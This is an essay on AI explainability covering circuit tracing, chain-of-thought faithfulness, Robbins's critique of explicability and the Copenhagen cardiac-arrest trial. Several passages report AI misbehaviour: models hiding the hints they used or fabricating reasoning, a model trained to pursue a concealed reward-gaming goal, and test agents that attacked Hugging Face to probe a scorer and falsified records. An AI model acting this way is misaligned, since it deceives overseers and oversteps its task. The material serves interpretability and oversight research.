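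The reason a model gives for its answer sometimes matches a reason that researchers can find inside it. Lindsey and colleagues gave the same model the case of a woman, 30 weeks pregnant, with abdominal pain, a headache and high blood pressure, and asked which other symptom to ask about. It suggested visual disturbances and explained that her condition strongly suggested preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. Features for preeclampsia were active before the model named the condition. When the researchers suppressed them, the model instead suggested asking about loss of appetite, which would fit a disease of the bile ducts or gallbladder.

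This was a textbook case, and the researchers caution against using it to justify trusting medical answers without an expert. In another case, a man had swollen ankles and shortness of breath, and the model recommended asking about chest pain. The researchers could not tell whether it was weighing two diagnoses or had simply associated heart trouble with chest pain. A doctor who reads only the model's text has even less evidence of how it reached its answer, since a faithful rationale and an invented one can look the same.

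### Reasoning written before the answer

Claude's reply about carrying came after its answer, so the reply cannot have produced the answer. A chain of thought comes before the answer, and the model draws on it while writing the rest. If Claude had written out the steps first, it might have used them. The addition case is therefore not direct evidence against chains of thought as explanations.

Lindsey and colleagues compared three cases. In one, the model had to compute the square root of 0.64, and the graph showed that it really did so by taking the square root of 64. In another, it had to find the cosine of 23,423, which it could not compute directly. It wrote that it had used a calculator, though it had none, and the researchers found no sign of a calculation.

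In the third case, the model had to find the same cosine and multiply it by 5, but the user said they had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. The model worked backwards. Since 4 ÷ 5 = 0.8, it gave 0.8 as the cosine and multiplied by 5 to reach 4. Someone checking only the multiplication would have found no mistake. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the model changed its reasoning to reach the new one. With the square root, the model kept to the correct answer whatever the user suggested.

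To see how common this is, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic in 2025 gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer. They used six kinds of hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a particular option. When a hint changed the answer, they checked whether the chain of thought mentioned the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39 per cent. Mehta (2025), in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, used the same basic design in more than 9,000 test cases and also found that models systematically underreport hints.

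The problem also occurs without artificial hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looks for inconsistencies on ordinary benchmark questions. For example, a model might answer yes when asked whether one river is longer than another, and yes again when asked the reverse, with a plausible argument each time. At least one of those arguments did not determine the answer the way it appears to. Models trained to reason at length did better on this test but were not completely faithful either.

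Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* that a chain of thought is neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretability. It is not sufficient because a fluent text can misrepresent what the model did. The claim that it is not necessary should be uncontroversial, since Anthropic researchers learned how Claude adds without relying on anything it wrote about adding.

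Zaman and Srivastava, in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, reply that the hint tests don't distinguish unfaithful explanations from incomplete ones. A model does many things at once, and an account a few sentences long must leave most of them out. In their experiments, many of the chains of thought that failed the hint test passed other tests of faithfulness, including more than half for some models. The models also mentioned the hint much more often when given more computation.

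The distinction is correct, but how much it helps depends on what the text leaves out. If a loan applicant's neighbourhood changed the decision, reasoning that mentions only her income and debts misleads her, even if every sentence is true. But a mathematician checking a proof can test the written steps herself, so she doesn't need to know what else influenced the model.

*Lie to Me* (2026), a study of faithfulness in reasoning models, describes research that distinguishes faithfulness from *monitorability*. A model that seems faithful may still be hard to monitor if its reasoning omits key factors, and models from different developers differ sharply in this. Researchers can also test a chain of thought by cutting it short, inserting a mistake or paraphrasing it, then checking whether the answer changes. If it never does, the model was probably not relying on the text. Research up to 2026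 suggests that faithfulness varies with the model, the task and the structure of the reasoning, so a good result on one test is weak evidence that a model will be faithful in another case.

### What a network has learned

In 2022, the philosopher Florian Boge distinguished two kinds of opacity in neural networks. *How-opacity* concerns how a network adjusts itself in response to data, and *what-opacity* concerns what it has learned as a result. Someone could understand every step of the training procedure, which is fairly simple, and still not know whether the network has learned to carry digits when adding.

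In *Explaining What Machine Learning Learns through Explainable AI*, Gim uses this distinction to criticise how people talk about explanation methods as if they all did the same job. Gim argues that many existing methods mainly make the computation more visible and leave the structure of what the network has learned largely unresolved. For example, a feature attribution for 36 + 59 could show that all four digits influenced the answer. They would do so whether the network had learned to carry, estimate or look up the answer in a table, so the attribution would not reveal which method it had learned.

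Circuit tracing is one of the better replies to this complaint because it identifies learned structures, such as "ends in 6 plus ends in 9", and shows what they do. It reduces what-opacity, at least for small sums, but does much less to reduce how-opacity. The argument about 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 shows why a network of this kind needs intermediate steps, but nobody has traced how training produced these particular steps.

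Knowing what a network has learned matters most when its outputs don't clearly show it. Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a version of Claude to have a hidden goal. Developers often train language models using a *reward model*, a second model that scores the first one's answers. This version of Claude learned to exploit supposed flaws in the scoring, one of which was that poems scored higher when followed by a verse about the poem itself. The training also penalised Claude for mentioning the flaws, so asking it about its motives was unlikely to reveal the goal.

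Lindsey and colleagues found a feature that represented these flaws. It was active in all 100 short conversations they tested, whatever the topic, but in only one of 100 when they removed the conversational formatting. When they suppressed this feature and related ones, the probability that such a verse would follow a poem fell from about 48 per cent to 12 per cent. The researchers knew what to look for because Marks and colleagues had planted the goal, and finding a goal that nobody suspected would be much harder.

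Gim concludes that strong forms of trust based on explanation require access to the learned structures that produce the output, not just reliable predictions. The hidden goal supports this, because a person who had seen hundreds of such poems could predict the extra verse quite well without knowing that the same goal also affected the model's recipes and its advice about law schools.

### Explaining an attack by the attackers' reasons

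Zednik counts reasons among the things that can explain a system. Investigators relied on reasons after AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, in July 2026. OpenAI was testing the agents, language models that carry out a task over many steps, on a set of hacking tasks. According to The Decoder, OpenAI reported that the agents attacked Hugging Face to steal solutions to the test.

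METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reaches a different conclusion in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). It found that the agents seemed to carry out the attack mainly to understand how the automatic scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible because of unintended faults in the test. They already had a way to produce the required answers, so they had little to gain by stealing them. But they believed the scorer would also check whether they had obtained the answers in the intended way, and they wanted to find out how to get past that check. As far as METR knows, OpenAI had not set up such a check.

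A false belief therefore explains much of what the agents did. Someone who knew only how the scorer really worked could not have made sense of the attack. A diagram of features would not have been a practical substitute either, because tracing a few dozen words takes hours and the investigators had more than a thousand very long records. Explaining the attack by the agents' reasons also helps OpenAI see what to change. For example, removing impossible tasks would take away one motive for cheating, though others might remain.

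Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They had more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 records of individual agents, including their chains of thought. This material is better evidence than a reply to "how did you get that?" because the agents wrote it while they were working, and other agents acted on their messages. In some of their reasoning, the agents acknowledged that the attack was outside their assigned tasks, which one would not expect if they were trying to look innocent.

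The evidence still has serious limits. Three people had far too much material to read, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that METR describes as often unreliable. A small part of the agents' communication is missing from the data. Agents had successfully falsified passages in about 7 per cent of the records METR evaluated, though only on a small scale. OpenAI could redact the report and limited verbatim excerpts from chains of thought to thirty, so readers have to rely on paraphrases for the rest. METR says the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where it notes otherwise.

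The research on hints adds another reason for caution, because a chain of thought can omit the factor that determined a decision. A motive that appears repeatedly in both the messages and the actions of hundreds of agents is more credible than one that appears in a single text. But these agents ran on a small number of models, so they may all have omitted the same factor. Repeating the experiment with agents that knew exactly how the scorer worked would be one test of METR's explanation. If they attacked just as often, the explanation would be wrong or at least incomplete.

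METR also doesn't explain how the agents came to have these motives. The Decoder reports that METR wants AI companies to investigate what "motives" were behind serious incidents and how training and deployment produced those motives. The quotation marks are sensible, because we can find that citing an agent's aims helps predict what it will do without settling whether it really wants anything.

### Is part of a mechanism enough?

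By Humphreys's strict definition, Claude is still opaque to the researchers who traced its addition, because they know only some of the relevant elements. But explaining a sum doesn't require full transparency, just as explaining a refused loan doesn't. Philosophers of science use the term *mechanism sketch* for an account of a mechanism that has known gaps, and biologists had useful sketches of how cells work long before they could explain the chemistry. Lindsey and colleagues compare their tools to early microscopes.

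Evidence supports the addition account. Changing the parts it names changes the answer, mostly in the way it predicts, and the same parts play similar roles in other texts. The imitation network does not reproduce Claude exactly, so the researchers add corrections for each prompt and show them in the diagram as "error nodes". Nobody can interpret these, but their size indicates how much of the calculation the account leaves out. The approximations of COMPAS included no such measure. Fleisher argued that an idealised model can leave things out and still be informative, and such a model is easier to trust when readers can see how much it leaves out.

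The harder objection is that some of the unexplained activity might be a rival mechanism, something like carrying. The interventions make it unlikely that carrying was the main route to 95, but they cannot rule out a small contribution. This worry is realistic because Lindsey and colleagues found several routes to the same answer in almost every prompt they studied. When Claude named Austin as the capital of the state containing Dallas, one route went from Dallas to Texas to Austin, and another went straight from Dallas to Austin. An account that mentioned only one route would be true but would make the model look more orderly than it is.

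For this reason, an incomplete description of a mechanism can show that something contributed to an output, but it is poor evidence that something else did not. The researchers found no calculation behind the model's invented cosine, but they conceded that the model might have been doing one they could not see. They also say that if their methods found nothing wrong with a model, that would be only slight evidence that it was safe.

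An engineer who wants to know how a model got 95 can accept a partial account and keep looking for the rest. But a partial account cannot assure a regulator that an applicant's birthplace had no effect on a bank's refusal, because the effect might lie in the part that nobody has traced. The regulator would do better to change the birthplace in many applications and see whether the decisions change.

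## Go moves, card-fraud alerts and content feeds: systems said to need no explanation

Tracing how Claude added 36 and 59 was a research project, although anyone with a pencil can check that the answer is 95. Before asking developers for that much work, or even for a sentence of explanation, one should ask whether they owe it to anybody. Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, thinks that for a great many systems they don't. He is the philosopher who would keep machine learning out of any decision that requires an explanation, and he objects to the principle, common in AI ethics guidelines, that AI must be "explicable". His argument has three steps:

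1. The need for an explanation comes from a decision and the harm it could do, whoever or whatever makes the decision.
2. Many AI decisions can do little or no harm. Requiring all AI to explain itself would rule out useful systems and protect nobody.
3. Where a decision does need an explanation, a person can check the explanation only if she already knows which considerations are acceptable. But then programmers could write those considerations into an ordinary program, and nobody would need machine learning.

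### A blow and a dance

Robbins illustrates the first step with his daughter. When she hits her brother, he demands to know why, because she has hurt someone. When she suddenly starts to dance and he asks why, he doesn't mind if she shrugs and says she doesn't know. Only some of the things children do call for an explanation, so it would be silly to require children in general to be explicable.

Under existing American credit law, a lender's duty to give reasons for a decision does not depend on whether the lender automated it.

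Unlike a child, an AI system may be impossible to question after the fact. Doshi-Velez and Kortz (2017) point out in *Accountability of AI Under the Law* that people usually remember enough about a decision to explain it later, whereas an AI system keeps no record unless someone designs it to. A parent can wait to ask questions until somebody gets hurt, but a developer who waits that long may find that the inputs, or the version of the model that used them, no longer exist. So even if only some decisions need explaining, someone has to work out beforehand which systems might make them.

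### Who wants every system explained?

Robbins admits that the people who wrote these principles probably don't mean to cover all AI. His complaint is that their wording either does cover it or leaves the limits unclear. Among others, he quotes the philosopher Luciano Floridi and his colleagues, two NGOs (the Future of Life Institute and the Public Voice), Google, Microsoft's chief executive Satya Nadella and the writer James Bridle. Their statements differ a good deal in how much they cover:

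| Who | What the statement asks for | Would it cover a move in a board game? |
|---|---|---|
| Floridi and colleagues | Explanations from AI systems that make "socially significant decisions" | No |
| Future of Life Institute | A way to find out why a system caused harm, and an explanation of any part it plays in a judicial decision | No |
| The Public Voice | The basis of an AI decision, for the individuals it concerns | Perhaps, if it concerns the opponent |
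| Google | "Relevant explanations" | Unclear |
| Nadella | Public awareness of how the technology works and what its rules are | Yes |
| Bridle | The ability of every intelligent machine to explain itself to humans | Yes |

Only Nadella and Bridle seem to want every system explained, and neither clearly asks for a reason behind every output. A company could meet Nadella's demand by publicly describing how its program works. Someone can therefore consistently want a little information about every system and detailed reasons for only a few decisions. Much of the disagreement disappears once people separate the question of how many systems need explaining from how much explanation each one needs.

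Robbins has a good reply to the more careful statements of the principle. Once they list the significant decisions, that list alone determines which decisions need an explanation, and the principle no longer has anything to do with AI. This supports the first step of his argument, but it shows only that some of these principles need better wording, since most of their proponents could accept the list.

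### Moves, alerts and moles

In May 2017, AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI lab DeepMind, beat the world champion Ke Jie at the board game Go. It gave no reasons for its moves. Robbins sees nothing wrong with that, because a terrible move could have lost AlphaGo the game but could not have harmed anyone. (Robbins misdates the match to 2015.)

Robbins's second example is card fraud. Banks use machine learning to spot fraudulent payments, and when the software flags one, the bank locks the card until the customer confirms that she made the payment. False alarms are annoying, but Robbins thinks the only thing that matters is whether the software performs well compared with other methods. He thinks explanations exist to let the person using a system accept, challenge or overrule its output. He regards the customer as the one who finally decides, and she can already do all three without an explanation.

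He applies similar reasoning to a program that analyzes emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest, and to one that classifies moles in photographs as malignant or benign. He argues that if the program classifies a mole as malignant, the only consequence is a biopsy, which will show whether the program was right. This overlooks patients whose melanomas the program classifies as benign. They may get no biopsy, and may not learn of the error until the cancer has spread. Being able to check an output makes a system safer only if someone does check it, and people tend to check alarms more often than negative results.

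The Go example does not have this problem. Nobody owed Ke Jie an explanation of AlphaGo's moves, though he might have liked one, and it might have made him a better player.

### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

Robbins accepts that explanations can be useful where nobody is owed one. His later paper, *When is Explainable AI Useful?* (Robbins, 2025), describes grandmasters who comment on a chess game with the help of a computer program. When the program recommends a move, they ask for the idea behind it, because the idea, unlike the move alone, would help them in other games.

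Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tried to extract such ideas and teach them. AlphaZero is a DeepMind program that taught itself chess without any human knowledge of the game. Before moving, it looks ahead along many possible lines of play and picks the most promising. The researchers compared the activity inside its network along a line it chose with the activity along a line it considered and rejected. They then searched for a list of numbers, *v*, that satisfies this condition at every step:

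*v · (activity in the chosen line) > v · (activity in the rejected line)*

The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. If *v* meets the condition, it represents something the chosen plan has more of than the rejected one. The researchers made most of *v*'s entries zero to keep it as simple as possible, and called the result a concept.

The researchers tried to teach each candidate concept to an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero by training it on example positions, and this stage eliminated 97.6 per cent of the candidates. They then dropped 27.1 per cent of the remainder because patterns from human games described those concepts at least as well as patterns from AlphaZero's games did. The remaining concepts were more likely to be new to people.

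Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn some of the concepts. Each solved a set of chess puzzles, saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred lines of play, and then solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were, and each player worked on a different set. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Solved before teaching | Solved after teaching |
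|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke Black into advancing a pawn in front of the king, then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The detour weakens the king's defences, though it looks pointless. Several moves later, White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still stand better, whereas the same sacrifice would lose if the pawn had not advanced.

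The results are encouraging but weak. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. The study had no comparison group of players who practised on other positions, so scores may have risen only because the teaching prompted the grandmasters to look for stranger moves. Schut and colleagues mention this possibility, though they think it is less likely with such experienced players, and they call the study a proof of concept.

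The players improved without being given reasons in words, and the researchers struggled to describe the concepts. Páez, who measures understanding by successful use, would say the grandmasters still understood something about AlphaZero. Low stakes are therefore a poor reason to stop studying a system, since the benefit of understanding it can be unrelated to the harm it can cause. This doesn't show that DeepMind wronged Ke Jie by leaving its system's moves unexplained.

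### Recognising a bad reason

The third step of Robbins's argument is the most ambitious because it also covers high-stakes decisions. He imagines a system that explains why it refused a loan by citing the applicant's short height and his address in a neighbourhood where most people have dark skin. Robbins calls this a terrible explanation. A good one might cite the applicant's savings, debts, income and rent. But if the bank can tell the two apart, he says, it already knows which factors should count and can program them directly.

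The example works against his argument, because he could see that the explanation was terrible without first listing everything that may count in a lending decision. People routinely recognise bad reasons this way. Doshi-Velez and Kortz give the case of a surgeon who refuses to operate because of the phase of the moon. Anyone can tell that this is a bad reason without knowing much about surgery. To recognise a bad reason for a lending decision, a bank likewise needs only some idea of what is irrelevant or forbidden, and nobody could write a lending program from that alone.

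Even a complete list of acceptable considerations would leave out how much each one should count. A bank might approve of considering income, debts and years at an address without yet knowing how to weigh them. In the published loan formula, another year at the same address counted as much as €4,000 of income. Machine learning can work out such weights from past loans, and people can then check the result. Rudin's rules for predicting arrests came about in this way. Robbins says that once machine learning has found a new consideration, programmers can build it into an ordinary program. That may well be a good policy, but it still relies on machine learning to find the consideration.

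His argument does work where people cannot tell good reasons from bad ones. He imagines a program that explains each brushstroke of a modern painting. People have no agreed list of reasons for brushstrokes, so they could not use the explanation to overrule the program's choice. Similarly, if a diagnosis depended on a very specific eye colour, a doctor would have to test whether that was a mistake or a discovery.

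By 2025 Robbins had a stronger objection. A bank would not normally give its software an applicant's race, but a neural network might combine address, name and other details into a substitute for race that no one would recognise. Explanations produced afterwards would not necessarily reveal it. He compares them to translations from a language nobody can read, because we cannot check them against the original. He concludes that such explanations have no ethical value, though scientists may still use them to form hypotheses.

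He is right that a list of respectable factors cannot show that a decision was free of bad ones. But people can test an explanation without understanding how the system works. Doshi-Velez and Kortz describe altering the input slightly, working out what the explanation implies for the new case, and seeing whether the system's output agrees. Anyone who can run the system can count how often it does. An explanation that passes many such tests can give the bank a reason to investigate, as an approximation of COMPAS could for a defence lawyer, and that has some ethical value. However, to find out whether software has constructed a substitute for race or age, someone has to know the race or age of the people in the data, so the bank may need to collect information that it must not use for lending.

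### Two earlier tests

Two years before Robbins's first paper, Doshi-Velez and Kim wrote in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017) that not all machine learning needs explaining. They exempt systems whose mistakes have no significant consequences, and problems that people have studied so well, and tested so thoroughly in real use, that they trust the system even though it isn't perfect.

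Their examples are software that places adverts, machines that sort post by postcode, and systems that stop aircraft from colliding. On this view, a system needs no explanation if its mistakes matter little or if it has a long record of reliable use. The aircraft system can qualify only through its tested record, because a mid-air collision is about as serious as a mistake can be.

The need for explanation comes from what Doshi-Velez and Kim call incompleteness, meaning that nobody has written down everything the system should achieve. Engineers can calculate the uncertainty in an estimate of a missile's position, but they can't calculate how much a list of goals leaves out. For example, developers might design a medical program to control patients' cholesterol and forget to consider whether patients will stick to the treatment. The program could then score very well but help few people.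 A doctor who read an explanation of its recommendations might notice that the program doesn't take into account whether her patient will take the pills.

Doshi-Velez and Kortz start from the demands that people and courts already make of human decision-makers. Explanations take time and effort, and a doctor who explained every diagnosis to a colleague would see fewer patients. They find that society generally considers an explanation worth the cost when a decision affects someone other than the person who made it, when it would be useful to know about an error, and when there is some reason to suspect one. A gambler who wins at roulette need not explain his bet, because the casino could do nothing with the answer. These conditions give different results for the two systems that Robbins considers harmless:

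| Condition | A move that beat Ke Jie | A wrongly blocked card |
|---|---|---|
| Someone else is affected | Yes, he lost | Yes, the customer cannot pay |
| Knowing about an error would be useful | Hardly, since the result stands | Yes, the bank could prevent the next one |
| There is reason to suspect an error | No | Yes, the customer knows she made the payment |

The blocked card meets all three conditions. Doshi-Velez and Kortz treat them as matters of degree, so a single false alarm that the customer can clear up in a minute may not be worth explaining. But they say that strong grounds for suspicion can justify demanding an explanation of a fairly minor harm. If the bank locks her card every time she sends money to her mother abroad, letting her confirm each payment is no longer enough, and she can reasonably ask what keeps triggering the alert.

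The bank has a legitimate reason not to tell her everything, because a thief who learns that the software ignores payments under €50 can stay under that limit. Secrecy is therefore better justified here than it was for COMPAS. The bank could still tell her that transfers to a new country caused the blocks and offer to register her mother's account.

### Stakes that nobody can see in advance

Exempting low-risk systems requires knowing which ones they are. Robbins concedes that it would be incredibly difficult to show that an algorithm carries no risk of harm, and that people often don't know the possible consequences of its decisions. He wants systems to meet some standard of risk before anyone may call them harmless. Applying such a standard requires information about what the system does, who uses it and how often it goes wrong. An exemption for well-tested systems likewise requires records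 of the tests. So even Robbins's proposal seems to require a short description of every system to decide which ones to exempt.

Small harms can also add up. Suppose a bank checks 20 million payments a day and wrongly blocks one in 2,000. If each of those 10,000 daily blocks takes ten minutes of a customer's time, customers lose about 600,000 hours a year. Slow lifts also waste a lot of time, so the total alone doesn't prove that the bank owes anyone an explanation. Who loses the hours matters more. If most of the blocks fall on people who send money abroad, the software regularly burdens one group, even though each block looks trivial.

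No single customer can discover this. Doshi-Velez and Kortz note that certain subtle errors and kinds of discrimination may show up only in aggregate statistics, not in an explanation of one decision. Robbins makes a similar point about the mole program, which performs poorly on patients with dark skin. He says this has nothing to do with explicability, because the program doesn't use skin colour as a reason and is just bad at the task for some patients. He is right that people can find the problem without an explanation, but to fix it the developers have to learn why the program fails on those patients. Aggregate harm is therefore a reason to require monitoring of a system and explanations of the patterns found, but only a weak reason to require an explanation of each output.

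A further difficulty is that a system's outputs may be reused for a decision that does need explaining. A Go federation might compare a player's moves with AlphaGo's to decide whether he had cheated, and moves that nobody needed to explain to Ke Jie could then end that player's career. The first step of Robbins's argument handles this well, because the federation is making a new decision and has a duty to explain it. But the federation may be unable to do so if the developers kept no record of why the program preferred one move to another.

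Language models make this problem general because they have no fixed use, and so no fixed stakes. The same model may suggest a name for a pub quiz team and then tell someone whether his chest pain can wait until Monday, so its developer cannot permanently classify it as low-risk or high-risk. A company that builds the model into a medical service can judge the stakes but may know little about how the model works. The lender that refused OQ a loan was in the same position with SCHUFA's score. Even if the duty to explain attaches to decisions, developers have to give the people making them enough information to fulfil it.

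### Content feeds

*Interpretability and Explainability* (2020), a survey of the field, mentions film recommendations and mail sorting when it discusses doubts about whether interpretable machine learning is useful. Choosing the next video for one person looks about as harmless as choosing a move in a game, but Lazar used a platform choosing which posts to promote as an example of decisions that matter little individually and a great deal together.

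Content feeds fit poorly with the two exemptions that Doshi-Velez and Kim allow. The feeds' mistakes, taken together, have significant consequences. Platforms test their feeds constantly, but clicks, which are the easiest thing to test against, are the wrong measure. Robbins observes that anyone can verify a prediction that a user will click on an advert by waiting to see whether she does. Her clicks don't show whether she was glad she watched a video, or whether the feed gave voters a fair picture of an election. Doshi-Velez and Kim call this a mismatched objective, meaning that the system pursues something measurable that only partly represents what people want from it.

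Doshi-Velez and Kortz's conditions raise a different problem for feeds. Users seldom have grounds to suspect an error, because they don't see the posts that were left out. A woman who never sees an advert for an engineering job cannot complain that the software showed it mostly to men. Robbins raises much the same problem with loans, asking how, if an algorithm wrongly turns someone down, anyone will know that harm has occurred and demand an explanation. A rule that requires explanations only after evidence of harm may therefore never apply. But Doshi-Velez and Kortz also count distrust of the decision-maker as a ground for suspicion. Company directors can be tempted to benefit themselves at their shareholders' expense, so society may want boards to explain their decisions publicly and in advance, even when nothing looks wrong. Platforms funded by advertising are similarly tempted to keep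 people watching.

The EU's Digital Services Act takes this preventive approach. Article 27 requires online platforms, except those run by small companies, to state in their terms and conditions the main parameters of the systems that recommend content. They must use plain language, name the most significant criteria, explain their relative importance and describe any options users have to change the parameters. Users don't have to show that a recommendation harmed them or, as Article 22 of the GDPR requires, that it significantly affected them. Article 26 covers adverts, which Doshi-Velez and Kim exempted, and requires platforms to give users meaningful information about the main parameters that determine who sees an advert.

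Article 27 is consistent with Robbins's view in one respect. It covers automated recommendation of any kind, so a platform that ranks posts with a simple formula has the same duty as one that uses a neural network. It conflicts with his view on low-risk decisions, and here the law's position seems stronger. His main worry is that a duty to explain would force developers to give up powerful systems, but a platform can describe its main criteria and keep its system, and one description serves millions of users.

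Users may not learn much from the description. A platform could write that it ranks videos by "your interests and activity", which is true of nearly every platform. By the standard of Günther and colleagues, this is hardly informative, because it rules out so few ways the feed might work. Platforms should find it harder to be this vague if regulators enforce the duty to give reasons for the relative importance of the criteria. "We give most weight to how long you watch, because longer viewing earns us more from advertising" would be short and easy to understand, and would give users something to object to.

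Article 27 does not entitle a user to know why she was shown a particular video. This matters little for most videos, but a parent whose 14-year-old son has been shown gambling tips every night for a month has good reason to want more than the general criteria. Some rules, such as Canada's for automated government decisions, require a fuller explanation for decisions with greater impact.

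## A cardiac-arrest detector: when accuracy is said to be enough

Requiring more explanation as the stakes rise could lead to deaths if the system that works best is unexplained. The emergency-call program that Robbins mentioned is a good test of this requirement because it has the highest stakes of the systems he considers harmless. When someone's heart stops at home, a bystander has to start cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) at once, but the dispatcher must first work out what has happened from a frightened caller's description. The program analyses the conversation and alerts the dispatcher if it detects signs of a cardiac arrest.

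Robbins took his figures from a 2018 news report. The program was 93 per cent accurate, compared with 73 per cent for human operators, and it detected arrests about 30 seconds sooner on average. He thinks we should judge the program, like card-fraud alerts, only by how well it performs. He also says it cannot cause harm, because at worst it misses an arrest and leaves the dispatcher no worse off than without it.

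*What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* (Hildt, 2025) describes the version that Copenhagen's emergency service tested. A neural network turns the speech into text, and a classifier estimates the probability that the call is about a cardiac arrest. The program updates this estimate every second and displays an alert, without giving a reason, when the probability passes a set threshold.

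### False alarms and false reassurance

The program found fewer arrests in Copenhagen than Robbins's figure suggests. Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, report results for 169,049 live calls, of which 1,110 were about cardiac arrests:

| | Program | Dispatchers |
|---|---|---|
| Real arrests recognised | 85.0% | 77.5% |
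| Other calls correctly passed over | 97.4% | 99.6% |
| Suspected arrests that were real | 17.8% | 55.8% |

The last row is surprising next to the other two because arrests are so rare. Fewer than one call in 150 was about an arrest. The program wrongly flagged only 2.6 per cent of the other calls, but there were almost 168,000 of them, so it raised about 4,400 false alarms, compared with about 940 correct alerts.

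False alarms can do harm because ambulances are limited. Blomberg and colleagues calculated what would have happened if dispatchers had acted on every alert in their trial. Dispatchers would have recognised 54 more arrests and sent 1,519 more ambulances with lights and sirens, an increase of 2.7 per cent. That is about 28 extra ambulances for each extra arrest recognised. Many people would accept that trade-off, although recognising an arrest doesn't guarantee that the patient survives. But Robbins's worst case leaves out other patients who may wait longer for help as a result.

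The program could also make a dispatcher miss an arrest she would otherwise have caught. Robbins concedes this in a footnote, crediting Seumas Miller with the worry that operators may come to think there is no heart attack unless the program identifies one. The program missed 15 per cent of real arrests. It also had difficulty with dialects, foreign accents and callers who didn't speak Danish, according to Hildt. If dispatchers came to assume that no alert meant no arrest, those callers would probably suffer most.

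The Copenhagen results don't show whether this happened, because the trial compared only calls that the program had flagged. Dispatchers in the trial also had little reason to find silence reassuring, because the servers failed to process a quarter of all calls and the researchers hid about half of the alerts. In everyday use, silence would be stronger evidence against a cardiac arrest, and dispatchers would be more tempted to rely on it.

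### What the alerts changed

The trial ran from September 2018 to December 2019. The program flagged 5,847 calls, and the researchers randomly assigned 5,242 of them to two groups. Dispatchers saw the alert in one group, while in the other the program recorded it without showing it to them. The dispatchers, who were nurses and paramedics, could ignore an alert, but if they accepted it they had to send an ambulance and a vehicle with a doctor immediately.

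Blomberg and colleagues then excluded the false alarms, along with calls such as those in which someone had started CPR before phoning. That left 654 confirmed arrests:

| | Alert shown | Alert hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed arrests | 318 | 336 |
| Recognised by the dispatcher | 296 (93.1%) | 304 (90.5%) |
| Average time to recognition | 1.7 minutes | 1.7 minutes |
| Dispatcher began CPR instructions | 206 (64.8%) | 208 (61.9%) |

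None of these differences was statistically significant. The program detected arrests about 20 seconds before the dispatchers did, but showing them the alerts barely sped up recognition. Dispatchers who saw an alert recognised the arrest 20 seconds after it appeared, while the others took 22 seconds after it would have appeared.

The trial is better evidence against a large benefit than against a small one. The researchers designed it to detect a difference of 10 percentage points in recognition. By a rough calculation from their counts, the true effect could be anywhere from about 2 points worse to 7 points better. Dispatchers also had little room to improve on the arrests that the program flagged, since they recognised nine in ten of them without an alert. Their recognition rate for all arrests, including those the program missed, was much lower, at 77.5 per cent. Hildt notes that the program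 and the dispatchers tended to miss the same patients.

### Was the missing explanation to blame?

The trial cannot show whether dispatchers ignored the alerts because the program gave no reasons, since no group of dispatchers received explanations. Julia Amann and colleagues, whose analysis Hildt cites, suggest that adding explanations could be an efficient way to increase trust and compliance. Hildt says that no empirical study has investigated why the dispatchers paid so little attention to the alerts. She considers missing explanations, frequent false alarms, poor training and a lack of trust all plausible causes. Blomberg and colleagues say that in hindsight they should have taught the dispatchers more about the program.

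The false alarms alone might account for the result. A dispatcher who has learned that four out of five alerts are wrong has good reason to trust her own judgment instead. An explanation would help her only if it let her tell the correct alerts from the false ones. "The caller said he is making a snoring noise" might do that, since she could ask about the noise, but "These words resemble those in earlier cardiac-arrest calls" would not. Even a good explanation takes time to read, and the program was only 20 seconds ahead.

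To settle the matter, a trial would need a third group of dispatchers who saw the alert together with its reasons, and all the groups would need the same training. The Copenhagen trial does show that software can recognise arrests better than dispatchers can without noticeably improving what the dispatchers do. Whatever the cause, that is a problem for Robbins's advice to judge the program by its accuracy.

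### Aspirin, lithium and reliable black boxes

The bioethicist Alex John London gave the best-known defence of accurate but unexplained medical AI in 2019. He pointed out that doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieves pain, and that nobody is certain why lithium stabilises mood. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023), in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, and Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, both set out his reasoning, which goes roughly like this:

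1. Medicine often lacks a good theory of why a treatment works, and doctors rightly use the treatment anyway once they have evidence that it does.
2. A less accurate diagnostic system leaves some diseases undetected and sends other patients for needless tests.
3. So anyone who prefers a simpler, less accurate system must show that patients gain something that makes up for these harms.
4. Without that assurance, a blanket preference for simpler models is a "lethal prejudice".

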